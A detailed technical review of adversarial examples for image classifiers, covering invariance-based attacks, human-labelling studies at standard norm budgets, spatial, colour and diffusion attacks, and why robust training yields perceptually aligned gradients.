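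These norms are also far above the usual budgets. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) describes 3 as a common l2 budget for training on ImageNet. With *a* = 0.4, that budget is enough to replace about 19 pixels, roughly a 4×4 square. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 is too small to replace one pixel. An l∞ budget of 8/255 is too small to remove any object that contrasts with its background. At benchmark budgets, an attacker who wants to change the content has to make faint changes over a large area.

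### Invariance-based adversarial examples

In an ordinary adversarial example, the classifier's answer changes and the correct label doesn't. An invariance-based adversarial example is the reverse: people give the altered image a new label, but the classifier keeps the old one. Tramèr and colleagues define it for a source image x that the classifier f labels correctly. If O(x) is the label people give, the altered image x* must satisfy

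$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \neq O(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

The new label must also be a real category, so an unrecognisable smear doesn't count.

Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that turns every pixel black or white, using a threshold of 0.5, before it classifies a digit. Most l∞ perturbations have no effect on it, because nearly all MNIST pixels start close to 0 or 1. But the same step erases grey strokes just below the threshold, so an attacker can draw a 4 that becomes identical to a 1 after thresholding.

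To build such images for any digit classifier, the two papers use nearly the same method. For l0, it works like this:

1. Take a source digit, such as an 8, and every training digit with a different label.
2. Shift, rotate, shear and resize those digits slightly, and pick the version that differs from the source in the fewest pixels. Suppose this is a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the 8 and the 3 differ by more than half the range from black to white, and group them into clusters. One cluster might be the left side of the 8's upper loop.
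4. Apply every combination of clusters to the source. Three clusters give eight candidates, including the unaltered 8.
5. Use a network trained to generate digits to score how much each candidate looks like a real 3, and keep a convincing one.

The last steps remove changes that don't help turn the 8 into a 3, which halves the number of changed pixels on average. Successful examples differ from their sources in an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels. The simpler l∞ version aligns a digit from another class with the source, then moves each pixel towards that digit by at most ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit.

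Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label.

| Attack | Images with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| l0, automatic | 55% |
| l∞ of 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| l∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l∞ of 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| l∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

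The automatic l0 figure of 55 is uncertain, because Tramèr and colleagues also report that people kept the old label on 34 of the 100 images and reached no consensus on 18, which leaves 48. The 2019 paper gives 48 in its text and 55 in its table. For l∞ at 0.3, it gives 14 in the text and 21 in the table. The higher figures may count every image where the new label got the most votes, even without a consensus.

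A change within the standard MNIST l∞ budget of 0.3 can make some people read a different digit. The budget looked safe because Goodfellow found no two real digits of different classes closer than 0.76 in l∞. But people can read strokes that aren't fully white, so adding a grey stroke across a gap in a digit, or fading a white stroke to light grey, can change which digit they see.

### Robust training made the errors worse

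Tramèr and colleagues next checked how often classifiers agreed with the new labels, using only images that people had relabelled. One classifier, ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), compares an image with generated digits of each class. Another, Binary-ABS, does the same after turning the pixels black or white. Every classifier labelled 99% of unaltered digits correctly.

| Classifier | l0 | l∞ of 0.3 | l∞ of 0.4 |
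|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, l∞ of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, l2 of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The standard model did best in every column, though some of the perturbations exceed the limits a defence was built for. For example, the l∞ model was not trained to resist changes of 0.4. Binary-ABS shows the contrast most clearly. Under ordinary attacks with an l∞ limit of 0.4, it gave the original label 60% of the time, which looks like good robustness. On images within the same limit that people had relabelled, it gave the new label 8% of the time.

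The evidence for l∞ at 0.3 is weaker than the percentages suggest. If 21 images had new labels, the standard model's 33% is seven images and ABS's 14% is three. The standard model's results also changed between the papers. In 2019 it agreed with people on 54% of the l0 images, more than three of the five robust models and slightly less than the other two. It agreed with people on none of the l∞ images, which was no better than any of the robust models. The claim that robust training makes these errors more common is therefore based mainly on the 2020 figures.

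In a separate experiment that supports the claim, Tramèr and colleagues trained models with l∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. Models trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the relabelled digits. A model trained at 0.2 gained almost no protection against ordinary attacks at 0.3, but it was already worse than a standard model on relabelled digits at 0.3 and above. Rotating and shifting the training digits helped, but not enough for the models to match the standard model.

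Models can learn to ignore such visible changes because MNIST digits are so uniform. In MNIST, for example, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8, though it should be a poor one. Small changes to each pixel hardly affect this count. A model that relies on clues like this can score well on MNIST yet miss a stroke that any reader would see.

The same problem can affect classifiers with a mathematical guarantee. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier proven to keep the correct MNIST label on at least 87% of test digits under any l∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. On their 100 automatically generated examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 examples made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. A classifier that never changed its answer would get the same agreement scores, since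 people had relabelled 37% and 88% of the images. The proof correctly describes the classifier's behaviour, but it relies on the assumption that the correct label stays the same, which is false for the relabelled images.

### Could a better distance avoid the problem?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no simple distance can. They call a distance d aligned with human labels if, for every image x, all images with the same label are closer to x than any image with a different label:

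$$O(x_1) = O(x) \neq O(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(x, x_1) < d(x, x_2)$$

Anyone with an aligned distance could build a perfect classifier by keeping one labelled image per category and giving each new image the label of the closest one. Alignment guarantees that this label is right. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they have the same label and to 1 if they don't. So finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

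The trade-off arises because the norm does not align with how people label images. Let ε*(x) be the norm of the smallest change that makes people give x a new label. A model that is robust only up to ε*(x) may still misclassify images farther away that people label the same as x, while a model that is robust beyond ε*(x) will keep the old label on an image that people label differently.

The proof is sound, but alignment is a much stronger condition than a norm budget needs. Alignment requires every photograph of a dog to be closer to every other photograph of a dog than to a photograph of a cat on the same lawn. A norm budget requires only that no image within ε of the source has a different label. A limit of one level meets this condition for nearly every clear photograph, without the need for a perfect classifier.

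Only one side of the trade-off makes errors unavoidable. A model whose robustness extends past ε*(x) must misclassify the relabelled image, while better training could prevent the errors that a less robust model may make on distant images.

Still, no single positive budget is safe for every image. If someone turns a 4 into a 9 in tiny steps, the label must change somewhere between two images that look the same. However small the budget, a source image close enough to that point has a differently labelled neighbour within it. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to confuse than others. Sharif and colleagues suggested setting a separate limit for each image but had no automatic way to choose it.

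The argument also requires each image to have one true label. People often disagree about images near a boundary, as they did about the 18 altered digits that had no consensus label, and ε*(x) then depends on who labels those images.

### Do people still label images correctly at standard budgets?

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, most attacked images still look like their source, but some attacks change the label a person would give. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a model that classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack, the best result at the time. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the model got wrong.

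On these 2,629 images, the three people were on average 25 percentage points less accurate than on the unaltered versions. If they labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The attack caused about 660 of the errors, or 6.6% of the test set. People would have mislabelled the other 3% or so anyway, which isn't surprising at 32×32 pixels.

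Bartoldson and colleagues called 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. They kept an image if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most labellers made the same wrong choice as the model. The rest showed no clear object. Excluding the 727 images raises the model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%.

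The study is small, and the labellers knew its purpose. The 90% also doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them, because AutoAttack targeted the model. But Bartoldson and colleagues separately fitted curves to the results of many training runs, and these give the figure some support, because they predicted that model accuracy under attack would also level off near 90%. If about a tenth of the benchmark's labels no longer fit what people see, a model could get a perfect score only by giving answers that differ from theirs. The current leader scores 75.3%, well below 90%.

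Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports a similar effect for a classifier that combines predictions from several resolutions. In two images within the 8/255 limit, the attack changed the classifier's answer from "house" to "road" and from "sea" to "mountain", and a lecture audience chose the same wrong labels. This is an anecdote, since the audience saw only two images, chose from a short list of labels, and was listening to the defence's inventor. Fort's main finding gives a reason to check published norms. Another team's attack on this defence had a stated limit of 8 levels, but its code started each of up to 20 rounds from the previous round's output, so changes could reach 160 levels.

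These label changes come from attacks on models that resist ordinary perturbations. Gaziv and colleagues compared such models with a standard one. They showed 224×224 images of animals to 119 people for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among nine categories. With the l2 norm limited to 30, perturbations from an adversarially trained model changed about 90% of people's answers, while those from a standard model changed very few. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

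Gaziv and colleagues could also steer people towards a chosen category. At a norm of 30, people picked the intended category 60% of the time, and the effect first passed 10% at a norm of about 9. Blending in a real photograph from that category had no measurable effect within the same limit. Perturbations from adversarially trained models often contain recognisable features of the new category. A norm of 30 is ten times the common training budget, and equals about 20 levels per value if spread evenly, so these results don't apply to standard budgets. But they show that l2 fails to separate changes that alter what people see from changes that don't, even when the same kind of attack produces both.

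Standard models can produce perturbations that affect people slightly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people who saw images only briefly made more errors on perturbed ones. When neither available answer was correct, they also leaned towards the one the attack had targeted. Sharif and colleagues point out that these perturbations were larger than usual. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues also found that subtle perturbations can influence people, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). These effects are much weaker than the label changes Gaziv and colleagues measured.

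*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still says that a small norm limit often makes the perturbation imperceptible, and it uses a limit of 8/255. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, lowers the limit to 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale tissue images, partly to avoid changing the true labels. It keeps 8/255 for its other image sets, including CIFAR-10, because earlier papers used it.

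## Can a large-norm change go unnoticed?

Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel gives each pixel the value of its neighbour, so the perturbation at each pixel is the difference between two adjacent pixels. In a clear sky this difference is close to zero, but along the edge of a dark roof against the sky it can be most of the range from black to white.

Shifting a picture by one pixel can produce a large l2 norm if the picture has even one sharp edge. Suppose a 224×224 colour picture, with values from 0 to 1, is black on the left and white on the right. A one-pixel shift changes one column of 224 pixels, or 672 values, by 1 each, which gives an l2 norm of √672, or 25.9. Noise that changes every value by 8/255 has an l2 norm of 12.17, less than half as large. If the picture instead faded evenly from black to white across its width, the same shift would change each value by about 1/255,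 and the l2 norm would be about 1.7.

A larger shift can even produce a smaller norm. If the picture consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it by one pixel reverses every value and gives the largest possible norm, 388, but shifting it by two pixels gives a norm of zero, apart from the border.

### Shifts and rotations

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues used shifts and rotations as attacks. Sharif and colleagues measured two of the resulting 32×32 images, a dog that a classifier labelled "cat" and a horse that it labelled "truck". In both, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values had changed, and the l∞ norm was at least 0.87. The l2 norm, which could be at most 55.43, was at least 15.83, more than 30 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

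The attack rotates an image by up to 30° and shifts it by up to about a tenth of its width and height. Engstrom and colleagues tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 per image. The table gives the accuracy of their standard models.

| Image set | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of 10 random changes | Worst of all 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
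| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Adversarial training with an l∞ budget gave little or no protection. The adversarially trained model scored 6.0% on CIFAR-10 in the worst case, and on digits it scored 1.2%, far below the standard model. Gradient search, which works well within a norm budget, was also a poor way to find rotations that fool the model. It left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 62.7%, while trying ten random changes brought it down to 20.1%. The loss has many small peaks as the angle and shift vary, and gradient search gets stuck on them.

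Both papers call the altered images visually similar to their sources, but neither tested this on people. A rotation of 30° is obvious next to the original. It also leaves empty corners, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with black. At 30° the corners take up about 15% of the picture, and if they were mid-grey before, blackening them accounts for an l2 norm of about 11 in a 32×32 image. (The lost corners don't explain the classifiers' errors. With a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.)

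These changes probably preserve the label, since a tilted dog is still a dog, but that doesn't mean they would go unnoticed. Very small shifts are more likely to go unnoticed, since Wang and Bovik's slightly shifted photographs looked almost undamaged, though a viewer who flicks between the original and the shifted picture can see even a small shift.

### Smooth warping

A shift moves every pixel by the same amount. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let each pixel move by its own amount. Their attack, stAdv, computes a displacement (Δu, Δv) for every pixel and fills the pixel with the colour at the displaced position in the source image. If that position falls between pixels, the attack takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones. The attack has no pixel norm to keep small. It penalises differences between the displacements of neighbouring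 pixels p and q:

$$L_{\text{flow}} = \sum_{p}\sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}$$

This penalty is zero for shifting the whole picture any distance, because neighbouring pixels all move together, but high for breaking up a straight edge. The result is usually a slight bending of the main object, with the largest movements near its outline.

Xiao and colleagues showed 93 people a warped photograph and its source side by side for two seconds, then asked which looked more realistic. People chose the warped one in 47.0% of 2,740 trials, and Xiao and colleagues concluded that the warped images are almost indistinguishable from natural ones. With that many trials, 47.0% is about three standard errors below the 50% expected from guessing, so people did slightly better than chance.

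This result is good evidence that the warped images look natural at a glance, but little evidence about whether people can tell them from their sources. If the second picture were a mirror image of the first, people would notice the difference, yet the two would look equally realistic and the score would be about 50%.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *SSTA*, asked more than 20 people the stricter question of whether two images were the same. The source image was on the left, and either an identical copy or an altered version was on the right. People had up to 100 seconds per image and could zoom in. The l2 norms in the table are calculated from each attack's average squared error on 224×224 images, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

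| Attack | What it does | l2 norm | Altered images that people spotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| stAdv | Moves pixels anywhere in the picture | 14.9 | over 90% |
| Chroma-Shift | Moves the colours but not the brightness | 7.4 | over 30% |
| AdvDrop | Removes some of the image's information | 6.3 | over 55% |
| SSTA | Moves pixels within the main object | 2.2 | 11% |

So the warped images that had seemed almost indistinguishable from natural ones were easy to spot when people had enough time and could compare them with the source. The attack's settings could also explain part of the gap, because Liu and colleagues ran stAdv themselves as a competitor to their own method, SSTA, and may have produced stronger warping.

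SSTA did well, but its change was small, so it doesn't show that people can miss a large one. It warps only the most prominent object and caps the displacement, and its l2 norm of 2.2 amounts to about 1.5 levels per value. In the threshold experiment by Sen and colleagues, the median participant didn't notice ordinary PGD noise on the macaw until it reached 2 levels. Comparing Chroma-Shift with AdvDrop is more informative because their norms are similar, yet people noticed AdvDrop's removal of information much more often than Chroma-Shift's displaced colours.

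The faded macaw in that threshold experiment is a clearer example of a large unnoticed change. The median participant didn't notice the fading until its l2 norm was about four times the threshold for PGD. However, the fading was a fixed pattern that nobody had designed to fool a classifier.

### Recolouring within a perceptual colour distance

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, hide perturbations in colours that people distinguish poorly. In their example, random noise of up to 15 levels is visible in the green channel of a bright green square but not in the blue channel, although every lp norm is the same in both cases.

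Their attack keeps small a distance called CIEDE2000, an international standard for the difference between two colours. For each pixel, the formula takes the differences in lightness (ΔL), strength of colour (ΔC) and hue (ΔH), and combines them:

$$\Delta E = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L}{S_L}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta C}{S_C}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta H}{S_H}\right)^2+R_T\,\frac{\Delta C}{S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H}{S_H}}$$

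The weights S and R_T come from large studies of how people judge colours. The total distance between two images is the l2 norm of the list of pixel distances ΔE. One version of the attack replaces the l2 norm in Carlini and Wagner's attack with this total. A faster version alternates between two kinds of step. If the classifier doesn't yet give the wrong label that the attacker wants, the step changes the image to push the classifier towards that label. Otherwise, the step reduces the colour distance.

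On 1,000 photographs of 299×299 pixels, the first version had an average l2 norm of 1.22, compared with 0.92 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Its l∞ norm was also higher, at 15.6 levels compared with 8.5, but its total colour distance was 41% lower. These perturbations are large only compared with the smallest ones that work. An l2 norm of 1.22 spread evenly over the image would change each value by 0.6 levels, which would be hard to see in any colour.

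Zhao, Liu and Larson acknowledge that the advantage may be slight when perturbations are this small. They expect it to matter more when the attacker wants the classifier to be confidently wrong, which takes larger changes. As evidence that these larger changes are invisible, they give example pictures and a low colour distance, which is the quantity the attack minimises. They did not test whether viewers notice the changes. They also report that the method works poorly in smooth areas with dull colours.

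CIEDE2000 fixes one of the l2 norm's faults, its equal weighting of red, green and blue. But it still compares the images one pixel at a time, so a smooth tint and a fine speckle get the same total if their per-pixel color differences are the same.

### New colours and textures

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) drops the limit on pixel changes. Its colour attack gives the photograph's lightness to a neural network trained to colour black-and-white pictures, along with hints, which are samples of the right colour at chosen points. The attack then adjusts the hints and their positions until the recoloured picture fools the classifier.

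The picture stays plausible because the colouring network has learned which colours things usually have. The attack takes its starting hints from areas where the network predicts the colour with high confidence, such as a grey road, and so leaves more freedom where many colours would be plausible, such as on an umbrella. When Bhattad and colleagues altered the colouring network itself, this constraint no longer held. In one picture the road turned blue, and the classifier labelled a clearly visible car as a tench, a kind of fish.

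The texture attack borrows texture from a photograph of the category the attacker wants the classifier to predict. It works best when that photograph already resembles the source image. The attack alters the source image so that features from adjacent layers of a neural network occur together more as they do in the photograph. It stops after a few steps, before the picture starts to look like a painting.

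To test realism, Bhattad and colleagues showed 598 people pairs of pictures for three seconds and asked which one was realistic. For comparison, they included the basic iterative method (BIM) at its normal strength and at a much higher one. BIM repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. The l2 figures are on the paper's own normalised scale, so they can be compared only with one another.

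| Attack | l2 | l∞ | How often people chose the altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, normal | 0.030 | 0.051 | 49.7% |
| BIM, strong | 0.118 | 0.210 | 35.5% |
| Colour, hints from 8 areas | 0.059 | 0.425 | 47.6% |
| Colour, hints from 2 areas | 0.098 | 0.489 | 43.7% |
| Texture, weakest setting | 0.041 | 0.198 | 43.3% |
| Texture, strongest setting | 0.080 | 0.315 | 40.6% |

The milder colour attack looked almost as realistic as normal BIM, even though its l2 norm was twice as large and its l∞ norm eight times as large. The stronger colour attack looked clearly more realistic than strong BIM, though their l2 norms were close. This supports the view that a smooth recolouring bothers people less than noise of similar size.

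Bhattad and colleagues go further and call their changes imperceptible, but their study can't show this. Each attack had at least 6,000 judgements, so a score of 40.6% is too far from 50% to be due to chance. The altered pictures were also apparently not matched with their sources. Each attack had 200 altered pictures but 600 different pairs, so many pairs must have combined two different photographs. The results by subject fit this explanation. With normal BIM, people chose the altered picture 75% of the time when it was from the merganser class (a kind of duck) and 27% of the time when it was from the photocopier class. If each picture had appeared beside its own source, perturbations that weak should have scored near 50% for every subject. Someone comparing an altered duck with an unaltered photocopier is judging which photograph looks more natural, and can't know whether either differs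 from its source.

*Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* (Xu, Tao and Zhang, 2022) later tested this attack and seven others. Participants saw each altered picture with its real counterpart for five seconds and said which looked unreal. At 500 steps against an adversarially trained model, the attack succeeded every time, but people took the altered picture for the real one only 4% of the time. Fooling a robust model takes larger changes, so this doesn't refute the earlier scores, but it shows that an attack on colour and texture can produce natural-looking pictures against one classifier and obviously fake ones against another.

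### Limits measured inside a neural network

Xu, Tao and Zhang's attack limits how far an image may move a neural network's activations. They first record how strongly each unit in a chosen layer responds to the training images. The attack may then change a unit's activation by at most a set number of percentile points. With a limit of 10 points, a unit at its median could move anywhere between its 40th and 60th percentiles. A fixed limit on the raw change in activation worked badly, because the same change can be large for one unit and trivial for another.

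At one setting, the attack fooled an adversarially trained model 97% of the time with an average l2 norm of 21.8. The change didn't go unnoticed. After a five-second look, people picked out the altered picture 64% of the time and took it for the real one 36% of the time. BIM with an l∞ budget of about 5 levels fooled viewers at a similar rate, with an l2 norm of at most 7.8 on a 224×224 image. The limit on activations therefore allowed nearly three times the l2 norm for about the same apparent realism. A lighter setting of the attack, with an l2 norm of 6.7, fooled viewers 42% of the time but fooled the model less often.

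*Demiguise Attack* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) replaces the norm in Carlini and Wagner's attack with an LPIPS-type distance. The perturbations often resemble a change of lighting or contrast. Wang and colleagues call them large but invisible, and show enlarged pictures of them but don't give average l2 norms.

The evidence that this change is invisible consists of example pictures and a distance that the attack keeps low. No viewers were tested. The eigen-distortion experiments by Berardino and colleagues are a reason for caution, because an attack that minimises such a distance may find changes that the distance scores as small but people can see.

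### Diffusion-based attacks

Several recent attacks use diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step. The attacker interferes with these steps so that the finished picture fools the classifier, and relies on the model's training on real images to keep the picture looking natural.

In *DASH*, Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025) compared three diffusion-based attacks with older methods, using computed scores to judge how the images look. A carefully tuned version of Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack did better than all three on ImageNet against an adversarially trained model.

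| Attack | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, tuned | 0.978 | 0.026 |
| DiffAttack | 0.892 | 0.076 |
| DiffPGD | 0.875 | 0.089 |
| AdvAD | 0.713 | 0.195 |

SSIM and LPIPS compare a picture with its source, so they can penalise a change that nobody would find odd in a picture seen alone. The human ratings that Fazlija and colleagues collected are better evidence of how natural the pictures look, and all three attacks that use image generators failed their test.

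## When do people see objects in a perturbation?

Perturbations computed on a standard model usually look like noise, even when magnified. For example, the perturbation that made GoogLeNet relabel a panda as a gibbon contains no recognisable gibbon. Perturbations computed on an adversarially trained model often show recognisable features of the new category.

The difference between standard and adversarially trained models already appears in the gradient, from which most attacks start. The gradient has one entry for each pixel value, so researchers can display it as a picture. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the gradients of adversarially trained models highlight the parts of an image that matter to people. The contrast grows when an attacker follows the gradient for many steps to raise a model's score for some category. With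 a standard model, the result is generally a grainy version of the original image, but with an adversarially trained model, the image comes to resemble the category.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) gave the effect its usual name, perceptually aligned gradients, in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* They showed that adversarial training is not the only cause, because the effect also appears in models made robust by randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that the effect doesn't require high robustness either, since it appears in models adversarially trained on small perturbations. These models resist attacks only weakly but classify ordinary images about as well as standard models. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and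 Elad found in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) that training a model to have aligned gradients can make it more robust.

### Why robust training favours visible features

A toy example shows how training within a norm ball can have this effect. Suppose a classifier must tell cats from dogs using 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1. Each value is on average 0.01 above mid-grey in cat pictures and 0.01 below it in dog pictures, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. A person would not notice this pattern. But the sum of the 10,000 deviations from mid-grey averages 100 for cats and −100 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 25, so its sign gives the right answer more than 99.99% of the time. Standard training therefore favors using this pattern.

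An attacker with an l∞ budget of 0.02, about five levels, can lower every value in a cat picture by 0.02. This brings the sum to about −100, and the classifier is then wrong more than 99.99% of the time.

Now suppose there is also a visible clue, a patch of 400 values that is 0.2 above mid-grey for cats and 0.2 below for dogs, and that this clue is right 95% of the time. The same attacker can only weaken it from 0.2 to 0.18. A model that learns from attacked images will therefore rely on the patch, ignore the faint pattern, and lose some accuracy on ordinary images. Changing its answer on a typical cat picture takes an l2 norm of 0.2 × √400, or 4, because the attacker has to push the patch past mid-grey, while cancelling the faint pattern would take only 0.01 × √10,000, or 1. The smallest successful attack on the robust model is therefore larger, and it changes something people can see.

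Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, add that adversarial training reduces noise in the gradient. A small attack of size ε raises the loss by roughly ε times a norm of the gradient, so training on attacked images keeps that norm low. Random entries in the gradient increase the norm without improving accuracy, so training tends to remove them.

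They also argue that training fills in missing parts of a pattern. If two pixels always have the same value, weights of 1 and 0 produce the same score as two weights of 0.5, but the first pair has an l2 norm of 1 and the second has an l2 norm of 0.71. Training therefore favours the even weights, which cover the whole pattern instead of half of it. This argument holds for l2 budgets but not for l∞ budgets, where the loss rises with the l1 norm of the gradient, which is 1 for both pairs.

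Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a more general account. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, so realistic images occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. At any realistic image, one can split a small change into a part that runs along this surface and a part that points away from it. Let u be small random noise, g the gradient of the model's output f, and "off" the part of each that points away from the surface. For small noise, the output changes by about g·u, and so

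$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\left(f(x+u)-f(x)\right)^2} \;\approx\; \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

The left side is the share of the model's sensitivity that comes from unrealistic changes, and the right side is the share of the gradient that consists of them. If a model is insensitive to unrealistic changes, its gradient must therefore consist almost entirely of realistic ones.

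Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction equally, so it isn't obvious why a model would lose mainly its sensitivity to unrealistic changes. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a model needs some sensitivity to realistic changes to tell a cat from a dog. It can lose the rest without making more errors on its training images.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this account. Strengthening the robustness term in training first made the models less sensitive to unrealistic changes, while their sensitivity to realistic ones stayed about the same. Strengthening it further reduced sensitivity to realistic changes too, and accuracy fell steeply with it. The gradients looked most natural at an intermediate strength, so more robustness does not always make gradients more recognisable.

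Srinivas and colleagues offer arguments and experiments, but no rigorous proof, that robust training produces this pattern. They also did not ask people what they saw. Instead, they used LPIPS to compare each gradient with the change that a diffusion model would make to increase the image's probability. This is a reasonable substitute for human judgments, but it is still computed by neural networks.

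### Averaging the perturbations of standard models

Perturbations from standard models may also contain recognisable features, hidden under noise. To test this, Menn and colleagues used many networks to generate perturbations for the same photograph, then averaged the perturbations. Averaging mostly cancels noise that differs between networks and preserves any pattern the networks share.

They used 270 networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they made ten copies of each photograph, added slight random noise to each copy, and computed a perturbation for it. This gave 2,700 perturbations per photograph to average. Averaging N independent noise patterns weakens the noise by a factor of √N, which would be 52 for 2,700 patterns. But the ten perturbations from one network are not fully independent, so the true factor is between 16 (√270) and 52.

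The averaged perturbations often showed the object in the source image, typically as a negative, with light and dark reversed. For example, a shark's outline appeared in the perturbation of a shark photograph. Adding this negative to the photograph lowers the contrast of the features that a network uses to recognise sharks. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. It is typical of untargeted attacks, which only need to stop the network from giving the right answer.

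To check whether other people could see these objects, Menn and colleagues took 200 averaged perturbations from BIM, rescaled them to make them easy to see, and divided them into four sets. Twelve people per set labeled each perturbation from a list of 20 categories. After the researchers dropped the best and worst scores in each set, people chose the source image's category 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

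They tested the perturbations from a single network on VGG-16, a network they had not used to make them, rather than on people. VGG-16 did no better than chance.

| Attack | VGG-16 accuracy, one network's perturbation | VGG-16 accuracy, averaged perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 5.5% | 56.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 4.5% | 38.0% |
| DeepFool | 5.0% | 38.0% |

Averaging also made the perturbations more effective. Menn and colleagues kept only the sign of each value and set its size to 0.02, so that all perturbations had the same l2 and l∞ norms. Four test networks correctly classified 81.8% of the unaltered images, 63.3% after a BIM perturbation from one network, and 13.2% after an averaged one. Applied alone, the part of the averaged perturbation that covered the object reduced accuracy to between 32% and 37%. The background part alone reduced it only to between 61% and 69%, although the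 background was slightly larger.

This is good evidence that many networks' perturbations share a visible pattern, but weaker evidence that this pattern is what fools any one network. If averaging weakens noise by a factor of 16 or more, a shared pattern with only a tenth of the noise's strength would still stand out in the average. The object-and-background test has a similar limit, because Menn and colleagues counted everything inside the object's outline, including any noise, as a recognisable feature.

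People recognised the source image in the perturbations, not the wrong answer. Features of a new category appeared mainly in targeted attacks between similar animals. A Siamese cat gained orange fur and stronger stripes when the target was "tiger", and a hen gained a larger, redder crest when the target was "cock". For very different categories, such as a car and a snake, the networks' changes had too little in common and tended to cancel out. Menn and colleagues present these cases as pictures and did not test them on people.

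### Brief glimpses

If perturbations contain features people can recognise, they might also influence what people think they see. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* by showing images so briefly that people made mistakes even on unaltered ones.

They attacked ten networks at once, at least half of them fitted with a filter that blurs the outer parts of the image, as the eye does. The perturbations had an l∞ norm of 32 levels, which is visible on a screen but doesn't change the category that someone with time to look would see. The main test used only images that fooled all ten networks. Each of 38 people saw an image for about 65 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random black and white patterns. They then chose between two categories (cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage).

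A perturbation can cause errors simply by making the image harder to see. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same image. Flipping keeps every lp norm the same, but the pattern no longer lines up with the image. The flipped perturbations hardly ever fooled the networks.

People made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in only 61 of 91 cases, where each case is one person's judgments of one pair of categories.

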